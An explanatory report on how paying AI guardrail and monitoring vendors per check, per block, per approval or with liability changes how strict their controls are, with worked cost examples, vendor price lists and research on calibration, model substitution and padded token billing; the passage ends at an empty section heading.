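# How paying AI safety vendors by outcome or by usage changes what their controls do

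## What AI safety controls are and how they are paid for

AI safety controls are programs, sometimes supported by people, that companies use to catch an AI system's harmful inputs, outputs or actions. A guardrail can block or change a request, an output or an action before it takes effect. A monitor watches activity and flags cases for review. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell these controls, as do many security firms. The buyer may pay for each check the control runs, regardless of what it finds (usage pricing), or for a defined result such as a block, an approval or an incident avoided (outcome pricing). The pricing method matters because vendors have considerable influence over how strict a control is, and some payment rules reward them for making it stricter or laxer than the buyer wants.

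### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support chat that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. A guardrail first runs an input check, which scores the message for problems such as abuse, card numbers or prompt injection (text written to make the model ignore its instructions). If the message passes, the language model drafts an answer and may call a tool that issues the refund. An output check then scores the draft before the customer sees it. Commercial products work at both points. For example, TrendAI's guardrail blocks malicious inputs before they reach the model and filters risky outputs before they reach users, according to its AWS Marketplace listing.

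Doubtful cases can go to a person. The service described on Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* page scores the severity of content in real time and lets the business review flagged items. Turbo360's guide to Azure costs gives the example of a learning platform that holds any student post above a set severity until a person has reviewed it. The shop might also hold large refunds for human review.

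Each automatic control gives a message a risk score and blocks or flags the message if the score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. At any threshold, the control will make two kinds of error: missed harms (false negatives), which are harmful messages it lets through, and wrongful blocks (false positives), which are legitimate messages it stops.

Some invented figures show the trade. Say 1,000 messages arrive in an hour and 10 of them are attacks. With the threshold at 0.8, the guardrail might stop 6 of the attacks along with 5 honest customers. At 0.5 it might stop 9 attacks and 40 honest customers. The stricter setting spares the shop three missed harms and costs it 35 wrongful blocks. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what each error costs, and "calibration" here means how well the threshold fits those two costs. (Statisticians also use the word for something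 else, namely whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.)

It is not always obvious whether the customer or the vendor decides how strict a control is. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lets customers adjust its confidence thresholds. Companies can connect Lakera Guard to their AI traffic through Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* plugin. In that setup, a Lakera project policy sets the detectors and thresholds, and the company's gateway receives a single verdict per call. Even when the customer chooses the threshold, the vendor typically trains the model that produces the score, sets the default and releases the updates, so a threshold of 0.7 may mean something different after an update.

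### Forms of payment

The shop could pay its guardrail vendor in at least six ways.

| Form | What the shop pays for |
|---|---|
| Per check | Every message or draft answer that goes through the control, whether it passes or not |
| Subscription | A period of access, often with a ceiling on requests or users |
| Per block | Each message or refund that the control stops |
| Per approval | Each refund that the control lets through, sometimes with a guarantee if the approval turns out wrong |
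| Share of savings | A percentage of the fall in, say, refund fraud, against a baseline in the contract |
| Fee with a penalty | A regular fee, less a deduction for each incident that the control missed |

Buyers owe per-check fees and subscriptions regardless of the control's result. The other forms of payment depend on the result, so they count as outcome pricing in the broad sense used here. The consultancy Bain defines outcome pricing more narrowly, separating it from output pricing by who bears the risk of poor quality. A vendor that sells output is paid whether or not the output was worth anything to the buyer. By that test, a plain fee per block is output pricing, because the vendor is paid even when the control blocks an honest customer.

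An approval fee with a guarantee comes closer to Bain's idea of an outcome. Riskified, which screens online orders for fraud, takes a percentage of the orders it approves and guarantees them against chargebacks, which are card payments that the bank later reverses. Its business is probably the closest to that of a guardrail vendor paid for what its guardrail lets through.

### What vendors charge

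Cloud providers usually charge per check. On AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list in August 2026, content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, where a text unit is up to 1,000 characters. Filters for "denied topics", meaning subjects the customer has ruled out, cost the same. Machine-learned filters for personal data and checks that an answer sticks to its source material each cost $0.10. Simple word filters were free. AWS also charged $0.07 for content filtering and $0.08 for detecting prompt attacks through a separate programming interface.

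The $0.15 rate dates from December 2024, when AWS cut prices by 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024).

AWS gives a pricing example similar to the shop's. A support chatbot takes 1,000 queries an hour, each with a 200-character question (one text unit) and a 1,500-character answer (two text units). With content filters and denied topics both switched on, the 3,000 text units are billed at a combined $0.30 per 1,000, or $0.90 an hour. That is about a tenth of a cent per query, and $648 for 30 days of continuous service. The percentages in the 2024 announcement imply earlier rates of $0.75 and $1.00 per 1,000 text units, at which the same hour would have cost $5.25.

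Google Cloud is cheaper still. It gives away the first 2 million tokens a month and charges $0.10 for each further million. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the same chatbot would use about 425,000 tokens an hour, which would cost around 4 cents. The comparison is rough, and the two products do not screen for exactly the same things, but that is unlikely to explain all of a twentyfold price gap. Microsoft charges for each text record, again up to 1,000 characters. Turbo360 puts the rate at $0.38 per 1,000 records, about half the $0.75 that *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave at the launch.

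Security firms vary more in what they charge for. On AWS Marketplace, Palo Alto Networks charges per API call for Prisma AIRS, while Check Point sells an annual subscription that covers 10 million requests. PointGuard AI's listing there has a per-user price for protecting live prompts and responses, and prices other modules by "units", roughly the number of AI assets under management. The marketplace's *F5 AI Guardrails* listing has a flat price of $100,000 for twelve months. Testing services set prices in similar ways. Gray Swan's *Free to Start, Built to Scale* page prices automated red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) per assessment or per model tested, rather than by the number of weaknesses found.

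### Where outcome pricing has taken hold

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) surveys the pricing of AI products generally, using public pricing pages and documentation as they stood on 16 and 17 September 2026. Gupta works at the payments company Stripe and left it out of the sample. The dataset has 75 rows: 52 products from the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, 14 cloud platforms that sell AI services, and 9 offerings that Gupta chose for their distinctive pricing. Each row with a visible pricing model got one main code, based on the plan a typical self-serve buyer would take.

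Of the 52 products from AI companies, 29 had a public pricing model. Sixteen of those sold a subscription with a usage quota, and one, Sierra, priced by outcome. Three products in the hand-picked group also priced by outcome. They were Zendesk's AI agents, Salesforce's Agentforce, and Intercom's Fin, which costs $0.99 per resolved conversation with a minimum of 50 a month. All four products do customer service. Gupta's explanation is that the vendor and the customer can both observe a resolved conversation, attribute it to the product and audit it well enough to bill for it (each vendor has its own definition of "resolved").

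The finding is probably broadly right, but the counts are uncertain. Twenty-three of the 52 products had no public price, and 12 of those 23 companies directed visitors to a demo or a sales call, where one would expect to find custom outcome contracts. An independent coder who checked a fifth of the rows agreed with Gupta on the main pricing type in 8 of the 11 cases with visible pricing. Agentforce's place in the group is also doubtful. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, Salesforce launched it at $2 per conversation and billed for every 24-hour session whether or not it resolved anything, which is usage pricing by this report's definition.

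Other surveys also find that only a small minority of companies use outcome pricing. Among AI-native companies and older software companies that had added an AI meter to their per-seat prices, Bain found that about 10% charged for outcomes, 55% for output, and 35% for effort, such as tokens or credits. Bratton's *ServiceNow and FedEx Reflect the Great AI Pricing Divide* reports a survey of 230 enterprise software firms in which 5% charged mainly by outcome and 31% expected to by mid-2029. In that survey, "outcome" meant a task that the AI completes, which Bain might well call an output.

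The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had also begun offering some major customers the option of paying only for completed tasks, such as handling a support interaction. The report appeared on 30 August 2026 and relied on one source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*. About a week later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes rather than use, according to Hu's *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. The terms, the prices, the customers' names and the size of the experiment are not public.

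Outcome billing moves the cost of failed attempts from the customer, who pays for them under token billing, to the vendor. As TNW points out, the vendor then has to recover that money in the price of each success. If an attempt costs 10 cents to run and works half the time, the vendor must charge at least 20 cents per success to break even.

OpenAI, Sierra and Intercom sell AI agents by outcome. As of December 2026, however, no guardrail, monitor or AI security product appears to be on public sale at a price that depends on results. Vendors may have negotiated such prices privately, but list prices are poor evidence of that.

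The gap is not very surprising. A resolved conversation leaves a transcript that both sides can read, but a guardrail's best result is a harm that did not happen. A month without incidents may mean that the guardrail worked or that nobody attacked. Sellers of ordinary software face a milder version of this problem. In guidance on outcome pricing quoted by PYMNTS, Stripe warns that a rise in sales "could stem from product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". The list prices above are direct evidence about guardrails, but evidence on how outcome pay changes a control has to come from other trades, where people have paid for denials, findings and approvals for decades.

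### Hidden effort and unmeasured tasks

The shop sees the guardrail's verdicts and the monthly bill, but not how many engineers worked on last month's new attacks or whether anyone read the complaints from customers the guardrail blocked. Economists call this moral hazard. One party decides how hard to work, another bears much of the harm from low effort, and a contract cannot simply require the effort because outsiders cannot verify it. Per-check fees do little to help, because a vendor paid a tenth of a cent per query earns the same from a careful check as from a careless one, at least until the buyer notices and leaves. Paying for results is the textbook remedy, since results depend at least partly on effort.

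Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the catch in a 1991 paper on what they called multitask problems. Their worker has several tasks that compete for attention, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Strong pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. A teacher whose salary depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the test does not pick up. In the simplest case, with one measured task and one that nobody can measure, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

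best rate = (V₁ − s × V₂) / (1 + R)

V₁ is the value to the buyer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and V₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The term s is the unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. R grows with the noise in the measurement and with the vendor's dislike of risk.

If V₁ = 10, V₂ = 8 and R is ignored, the buyer should pay the full 10 when the tasks do not compete at all (s = 0). The best rate falls to 6 if each unit gained on the measured task reduces output on the unmeasured task by half a unit, and to 2 if it reduces it by a whole unit (s = 1). If the unmeasured task is worth 12 rather than 8, the best rate at s = 1 is below zero, and a flat fee does better than any reward for the measured result. This last conclusion assumes that the vendor will put in some effort without a bonus, out of professional pride or concern for its reputation.

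A guardrail's blocks are easy to count because each one is logged. Its success at leaving honest customers alone is much harder to measure, because a customer who gives up and goes elsewhere rarely reports it. How much these two tasks conflict depends on how the vendor increases its catches. A better detector can reduce both missed threats and wrongful blocks, in which case s is negative and paying for catches also reduces wrongful blocks. Lowering the threshold also increases catches, but it blocks more honest customers. Training a better detector can take months, while someone can lower the threshold in an afternoon, so a fee per block seems more likely to lead the vendor to lower the threshold.

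## Working out how strict a control should be, and how each payment rule moves it

A buyer needs some idea of the right threshold before it can tell whether a payment rule is pulling the vendor away from it. The right threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the cost to the buyer of a missed harm, and F the cost of a wrongful block. Passing the request costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. The buyer should therefore block when

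p × H > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + H)

If a missed harm costs $50 and a wrongful block costs $1, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so the buyer should block even a request that is 97% likely to be innocent. This is a standard result. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a general version of the rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits, and notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

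Elkan's card example also shows why one threshold rarely suits every case. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. By the same logic, the online shop's guardrail should be stricter with large refunds than with small ones.

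Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make, and Elkan found it in a well-known credit dataset. A guardrail buyer would make the same mistake by counting each correct block as $50 saved and each miss as $50 lost. This double-counts the $50 and gives a threshold of 1/101, about half the correct one.

Estimating H and F is harder. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, discuss the problem for software that raises alarms about suspected network break-ins. Their F includes the time spent answering a false alarm and the slower service users get meanwhile. Their H includes the damage an intruder does before anyone notices and the cost of restoring the system. They suggest industry surveys as a rough guide but prefer a company's own records. For guardrails, F is above zero. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for a local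 language setting, reports from its developers' deployment experience that false positives can substantially degrade the user experience and increase maintenance costs.

### A million requests at three settings

Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and that H = $50 and F = $1. Its guardrail has three settings. These figures and the fees that follow are hypothetical.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Missed harms | Wrongful blocks | Buyer's loss |
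|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 1,980 | $151,980 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,900 | $59,900 |
| Strict | 97% | 5% | 300 | 49,500 | $64,500 |

The middle setting is best for the shop. Without a guardrail, the shop would lose $500,000, so even the lenient setting is well worth having.

The threshold formula gives the same answer. Moving from lenient to middle blocks another 9,920 requests, of which 2,000 (20%) are harmful. That is far above the 2% threshold, so the shop should block these requests. Moving from middle to strict blocks another 40,300, of which 700 (1.7%) are harmful. That is just below the threshold, so the shop should let them through.

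Small changes in the assumptions would reverse this choice. The strict setting becomes best if a missed harm costs more than about $57, or if more than about 1.13% of requests are harmful. A modest increase in attacks could therefore justify a stricter setting even if H and F stay the same. The formula would still hold, but doubtful requests would be more likely to be attacks.

Ulvila and Gaffney did a similar calculation with performance figures close to those of a real intrusion detector. In a 1998 test that simulated traffic at an air force base, 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were intrusions. If a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best of the detector's five settings caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms in 0.015% of innocent sessions. If intrusions had made up fewer than one session in a million, a setting that caught only 60% would have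 been better. If they had made up more than 0.71% of sessions, the best policy would have been to treat every session as an intrusion.

### Scores and probabilities

The formula needs a probability, but a guardrail produces a score, and a score of 0.02 may not mean a 2% chance of harm. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found they tended to be overconfident. Even the best of them at judging prompts had an average gap of 14 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

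Newer models have the same problem, including some designed to output probabilities. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) picked a limit on the share of harmful items among those passed, and set the threshold equal to that limit. With accurate probabilities, this should keep the share within the limit, but the share exceeded it in 42% of the settings they could assess, once by 73 percentage points. Two of their six datasets concerned document search. On the other four, which covered moderation and safety, the share exceeded a 15% limit in 15 of 29 cases.

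With a threshold of 0.15, a model called Jev was too strict on one moderation dataset and too lenient on another. On the first, it accepted only 69% of the harmless prompts, although just 3% of the prompts it accepted were harmful. On the second, 21% of the prompts it accepted were harmful.

The default threshold is also a poor guide. Many guard models use 0.5, which would suit a buyer only if the scores were accurate probabilities and the two kinds of error were equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety models in Southeast Asian languages, found that two fine-tuned guard models did best at about 0.1. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that Jev did best at 0.60. Both results are based on the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 does not account for how bad each kind of error is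 for a particular buyer.

A buyer can run the control on a sample of its own labelled requests, count the errors at each setting and multiply by the costs, as in the table above. This avoids having to trust the scores, though a small sample can mislead. When Messoudi and Mansar chose thresholds from observed errors alone, the harmful share exceeded the limit more often than before, in 52% of settings, but by much less on average. Adding a formal statistical test cut the proportion of settings over the limit to 8%. However, the test approved no threshold in 129 of 282 settings, so the system would have to block everything in those settings.

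### What the vendor earns at each setting

Now suppose the vendor chooses the setting and cares only about its revenue from these million requests. The usage price below is AWS's rate for 1,000 text units, applied to 1,000 checks.

| Payment rule | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 per 1,000 checks | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| $0.10 per block | $898 | $1,890 | $5,920 |
| $0.10 per approval | $99,102 | $98,110 | $94,080 |

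Usage pricing gives the vendor no reason to prefer one threshold over another, so it doesn't push the vendor toward a wrong threshold or reward it for finding the right one.

A fee per block produces rejection bias, a tendency to block doubtful cases because blocking pays better. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one triples the vendor's revenue, and 39,600 of the 40,300 extra blocks are wrongful. If the vendor could go beyond the strict setting, it would earn the most ($100,000) by blocking every request.

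A fee per approval produces the opposite tendency, approval bias. The vendor earns the most from the lenient setting, so a vendor with no other concerns would approve everything.

The approval fee's bias costs the shop far more than the block fee's, even though the vendor gains less from it. Under the approval fee, moving from middle to lenient earns the vendor $992 and costs the shop $92,080. Under the block fee, moving from middle to strict earns the vendor $4,030 and costs the shop $4,600. The shop's losses differ this much because a missed harm costs 50 times as much as a wrongful block in this example. If those costs were reversed, the block fee would be the more dangerous of the two.

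Elkan points out that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the best decisions. This gives a general test for payment rules. A vendor will choose the buyer's threshold if its losses from the two kinds of error are in the same ratio as the buyer's, in this case 50 to 1. The approval fee fails this test because the vendor loses $0.10 from a wrongful block but gains $0.10 from a missed harm. The block fee also fails, because the vendor gains from a wrongful block and loses from a missed harm.

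These calculations assume that the vendor maximizes revenue. There appears to be no published study of whether guardrail vendors change their thresholds when their pay changes.

### Adding liability for missed harm

The obvious way to fix the approval fee is to make the vendor pay for the harm it lets through. Suppose the vendor owes the shop the full cost, $50, for each missed harm that someone discovers and attributes to the guardrail. The fraction of missed harms for which this happens, the traced share, is likely to be well below 100%, since some fraud looks like ordinary refunds and some leaked data never turns up. The vendor's revenue after liability depends heavily on the traced share.

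| Traced share | Lenient | Middle | Strict | Vendor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $99,102 | $98,110 | $94,080 | Lenient |
| 0.5% | $98,352 | $97,860 | $94,005 | Lenient |
| 5% | $91,602 | $95,610 | $93,330 | Middle |
| 20% | $69,102 | $88,110 | $91,080 | Strict |
| 100% | −$50,898 | $48,110 | $79,080 | Strict |

The lenient setting pays best when the traced share is below about 1%, the middle setting from there to about 11.5%, and the strict setting above that. The same fee and guarantee can therefore produce approval bias at one company and rejection bias at another, depending on how good each is at finding what went wrong.

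Full liability leads the vendor to set a stricter control than the shop would choose. The vendor pays the whole cost of every missed harm, but when it wrongly blocks an honest customer, it loses only a $0.10 fee, while the shop loses $1.

In terms of the threshold, the vendor gives up $0.10 by blocking a request and risks p × (traced share) × $50 by passing it. It will block when

p > 0.10 / (50 × traced share)

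When every miss is traced, the vendor's threshold is 0.2%, ten times as strict as the buyer's 2%. The two thresholds match when 10.2% of misses are traced.

Alternatively, the buyer could change the liability so that, in this example, the vendor expects to pay $5.10 per missed harm. The vendor earns a $0.10 fee for each approval, so it would lose a net $5.00 on a missed harm and $0.10 on a wrongful block, which is the required ratio of 50 to 1. The contract should set liability at $5.10 per miss if all misses are traced, or $10.20 if half are. The buyer could also keep the full $50 liability and charge the vendor for wrongful blocks as well.

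A buyer who sets liability this way has to estimate the traced share, and the vendor may be able to influence it. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) models a company that pays one security provider both to prevent breaches and to detect them. In the model, the provider has a significant disincentive to put effort into detection. A guardrail vendor liable for traced misses would be in a similar position if it also kept the logs and investigated incidents. At the middle setting, a rise in the traced share from 5% to 10% would cost the vendor $2,500. Giving detection to a separate firm eases this problem in the model, but it creates other conflicts of interest and loses the advantages of doing the two jobs together, so in some cases the result is worse than with a single provider.

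### Renewal and effort

Vendors also want to keep their customers, which could outweigh some of the incentives above. Under the approval fee without liability, a vendor that chooses lenient over middle gains $992 but risks a renewal worth about $98,000 for the next million requests, so a 1% chance of losing that renewal would cancel the gain. Under the block fee, the vendor gains $4,030 by choosing strict, whereas the honest alternative would have earned it only $1,890, so even the certain loss of one renewal on those terms would not deter it. These ratios are the same whatever the size of the fee, but they compare revenue. Counting only profit would weaken the threat of losing a renewal in both cases.

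Renewal has an effect only if the buyer notices the change in strictness, and a standard test may not reveal it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* compares two sets of harmful prompts. Jev easily recognizes the prompts in AdvBench, and the share of them that the protected system answered stayed low across a wide range of thresholds. The harmful prompts in XSTest are harder for Jev to classify, and the share answered rose substantially as the threshold went up. A buyer who tested only with prompts like AdvBench's could easily miss a vendor's move from a middle setting to a lenient one.

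The vendor also decides how good the detector is, which the example has so far held fixed. Suppose a better detector would catch 95% of harmful requests at the middle setting instead of 90%, with no more wrongful blocks. That would save the shop $25,000. The vendor would gain nothing under usage pricing, gain $50 under the block fee, and lose $50 under the approval fee. With fully traced liability of $50 per miss, the vendor would gain $24,950.

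With the approval fee and an expected liability of $5.10, the vendor chooses the right threshold but gains only $2,500 from the better detector, a tenth of what the shop gains. If the improvement cost $10,000, the vendor would not make it, though it is clearly worthwhile for the two of them together. The vendor's choice of threshold depends only on the ratio between its losses from the two errors, while its reward for improving the detector depends on how large those losses are. To have the right incentive for both, the vendor would have to bear close to the buyer's full losses from both errors, and many vendors would probably refuse or charge heavily for it.

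Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, favor outcome contracts for AI services in general because of a similar concern about effort. They argue that payment per token can encourage wordiness, and that subscriptions can encourage a provider to lower quality to save money. One of their examples is a provider that quietly sends a task to a cheaper model, which a guardrail vendor could presumably do too.

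In an experiment on data from three language models, the customer wants the provider to use the best one. The best contract found pays $0.03 for a long answer without further inspection. It sends short answers to a costly evaluator and pays $0.47 for those judged good. Customers did 14% better under this contract than under the best simpler one. The experiment calculated what a profit-maximizing provider would do, so it is not evidence of how real vendors respond. But paying for close inspection only where a cheap check leaves doubt could be useful for guardrails, where labelling every request by hand would cost too much.

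### Attackers and other controls

The threshold formula treats the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers may respond to the control by giving up or changing their methods. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compared the simple cost rule with a game-theoretic model in which hackers adapt to the detector's settings. The simple rule frequently made the detector too strict or too lenient, and in most circumstances the company did better with the game-theoretic model. However, to use that model the company has to know what hackers gain and lose from an attack, which is difficult to estimate. For most guardrail buyers, the simple rule is probably still the sensible place to start, provided they recalculate when the pattern of attacks changes.

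Deterrence also affects the vendor's pay. Using a related model, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) found in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* that a detector's value to the company came from deterring hackers rather than from detection itself. If the middle setting deterred half of the shop's attackers, the shop's loss would fall by $25,000, to $34,900. A vendor paid per block would earn $450 less, because it would have fewer attacks to block.

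Other controls also affect how strict a guardrail should be. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, modeled a firewall, which blocks outside traffic, together with an intrusion detector, which sends alarms to human investigators. The firewall should let more traffic through with the detector behind it than when it works alone. They also found that two badly configured controls can be worse together than one of them alone, even if each is worth having by itself. The firewall is much like a guardrail and the detector much like a monitor, so a shop that adds a monitor with human review may want a more lenient guardrail. A vendor paid per guardrail block has a reason to resist that change.

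These results come from mathematical models of network security, in which companies and hackers both calculate their best moves. The models are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for any particular AI guardrail setting.

### Harm to third parties

Even a contract that gave the vendor exactly the buyer's incentives would leave out any harm the buyer doesn't bear. If an attacker tricks the shop's chatbot into revealing a customer's address, much of the harm falls on the customer. The shop's H includes that harm only to the extent that the customer complains, leaves or sues.

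Suppose each missed harm costs outsiders $10 on top of the $50 it costs the shop. The combined loss is then $69,900 at the middle setting and $67,500 at the strict one, so the strict setting is now better overall. The shop itself still loses less at the middle setting, so it has no financial reason to write a contract that moves the vendor away from that setting.

Legal scholars and economists have studied the same gap in online platforms. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that market incentives are not enough to make platforms police bad actors, partly because many of the harms reach people outside the platform's network. They also doubt the common objection that liability inevitably discourages innovation. In Hua and Spier's model (*Holding Platforms Liable*, 2025), liability gives a platform more reason to detect and block harmful firms when those firms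 cannot pay for all the harm they do. The best level of liability depends partly on how much of the harm users themselves bear. If the law made the shop pay the outsiders' $10, its own H would rise to $60, and it would want a stricter guardrail.

The shop's F may also leave out losses to other people, since an honest customer who is refused a refund can lose more than the shop does. If each wrongful block costs the customer $1 that the shop doesn't bear, the full F is $2, and the middle setting is best again even with the outsiders' $10 included. In *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024) consider both kinds of error in a model where the filter sometimes removes legitimate uploads. They favor ending the legal protection of platforms that promptly take down material after a complaint, but they also want copyright holders to have a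 reason to consider fair use before they complain.

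## Paying by usage

In the shop example, usage pricing earned the vendor the same $150 at every setting. The vendor's profit therefore depends on how many checks it sells and what each one costs to run. Accuracy affects profit only through renewals and reputation.

A vendor paid per check has a reason to recommend more checks, such as on every draft answer, every document the model retrieves and every tool call an agent makes. Only some of these checks will be worth having, but the vendor earns the same from all of them. It also has a reason to spend less on each check, much as a human moderator paid per item has a reason to work faster. Suppose 1,000 checks sell for $0.15 and cost the vendor $0.05 in computing. Switching to a smaller model that cuts the cost to $0.02 raises the vendor's profit by 30%. If the smaller model misses more attacks, the customer bears the loss.

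A language model provider may, intentionally or not, serve a version with 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) found signs of such substitution at commercial gateways, which resell access to several companies' models through one connection. They trained classifiers to recognize each model from its answers to 55 test questions, then put the same questions to ten gateways. The classifier recognized 97% of the answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5's. At three of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognized fewer than half, and at one of those three only 13%.

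A guardrail customer may have less to complain about in such a case, since it usually buys a filter rather than a named model.

### Settings, updates and blocked requests

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, customers choose which filters to apply to questions and answers, and AWS periodically updates the models behind those filters without customers having to do anything. AWS advises customers to keep testing their guardrails, which would also show whether an update had made a setting stricter or laxer.

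AWS's charges depend on where the guardrail steps in.

| What happens | Guardrail charge | Charge for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks the question | Question only | None |
| The guardrail blocks the answer | Question and answer | Full |
| Both pass | Question and answer | Full |

These rules make usage pricing not quite neutral. In AWS's example of a support chatbot, the question is one text unit and the answer is two. When the guardrail blocks a question, AWS therefore collects a third of the usual guardrail fee and nothing for the language model. With two filters at its US list price, AWS would collect about $889 in guardrail fees on the shop's million requests at the middle setting and $864 at the strict one, if every block came at the question stage.

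This approval bias is tiny. The vendor earns $24 more at the middle setting than at the strict one, compared with $4,030 more under the approval fee in the earlier example. Lost model fees could matter more to a provider that also sells the model. If each answer earned it half a cent, the 40,300 extra blocks at the strict setting would cost it about $200 in revenue. A security firm that sells only the guardrail would not have this reason to prefer leniency.

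### Buyers who check less

Usage pricing probably has a stronger effect on the buyer, who can cut the bill by checking less. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* says that each filter is optional and charged separately. In AWS's example, running two filters on a chatbot costs $648 a month. Leaving the chatbot's answers unchecked would save $432, and checking only one conversation in ten would save $583. A buyer can also replace the paid filter for personal data with a free one that matches fixed patterns. Patterns work well for card numbers but are likely to miss a home address in the middle of a sentence.

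The weaker option sometimes has other advantages. AWS introduced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). To use it, customers must agree to let AWS process their requests in more than one region. A company with strict rules about where its data goes might stay on the older tier for that reason alone.

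Free tiers carry a different risk. The free tier in Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* covers 5,000 text records a month, and the service stops at the limit. The example chatbot would reach that limit in 100 minutes. If the shop's software lets messages through when it receives no verdict, the shop would have no guardrail for the rest of the month.

At cloud list prices, these savings are rarely worth the risk. The middle setting saves the shop $440,100 per million requests, for a fee of about $900. Checking only half the requests would save $450 in fees and cost the shop about $220,000. But the person who manages the software budget sees the fee every month and may never see the missed harms. There appears to be no published data on how often buyers cut back this way.

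When checks cost more, checking only a sample may be reasonable. Suppose a monitor uses a large language model to read an agent's whole session, at 50 cents a session. Reading a million sessions would cost $500,000, as much as the shop would lose with no control at all. If the monitor reads a tenth of the sessions and recognizes 90% of the attacks in them, it has a 9% chance of catching a single attack, but an 85% chance of catching an attacker at least once in 20 attempts. Sampling therefore suits monitors that look for repeated abuse, but it suits guardrails much less, because each unchecked request takes effect.

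### Padded token counts

If a vendor bills for its monitor by the token, the buyer also has to trust the vendor's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows why payment per token rewards over-reporting. A model can divide the same text into tokens in different ways. It might write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word but pays for four tokens instead of two. Competition may not help, since a dishonest provider can advertise a lower price per token and recover the difference by inflating the count.

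Providers could be required to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers can challenge implausible divisions of text into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible division is computationally hard, but a simple shortcut still let a provider overcharge. They tested the shortcut on 600 prompts, with the models set to produce unusually varied text. For one small Llama model, the overcharge reached 11.2% when the model could choose among tokens covering 99% of the probability. It fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. A monitor would probably run with less randomness, which would limit how much a provider could overcharge this way.

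Payment per character removes the incentive, because the number of characters is the same however the provider divides the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that, among pricing rules that add up a price for each token, only those based on characters remove it. AWS and Microsoft already bill for guardrails by character count. Google Cloud bills by token, but at its rates an 11% overcharge would add less than half a cent an hour to the example chatbot's bill.

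Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem. Many language models write long reasoning before they answer, and a monitor built on one may do the same before it gives a verdict. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), reasoning tokens are invisible to customers but "are billed as output tokens". Reasoning often takes more than ten times as many tokens as the answer, according to *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Services that run agents can also charge for hidden calls to models, and *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) treats inflated call counts as a separate problem from inflated token counts.

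A fixed price per session would remove the reward for both kinds of padding. It would also bring back the incentive to run a cheaper check, because the vendor would pay for any extra reasoning itself.

Evidence on real bills is limited. Lin and colleagues found that eight of their ten gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. But the researchers calculated the expected amount from the token counts the gateways reported, so a matching bill does not rule out padding. One gateway with a matching bill reported about 365,000 output tokens for work that took 201,000 through the official service. Padding could explain the difference, but so could a different model or longer answers.

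### Auditing the count

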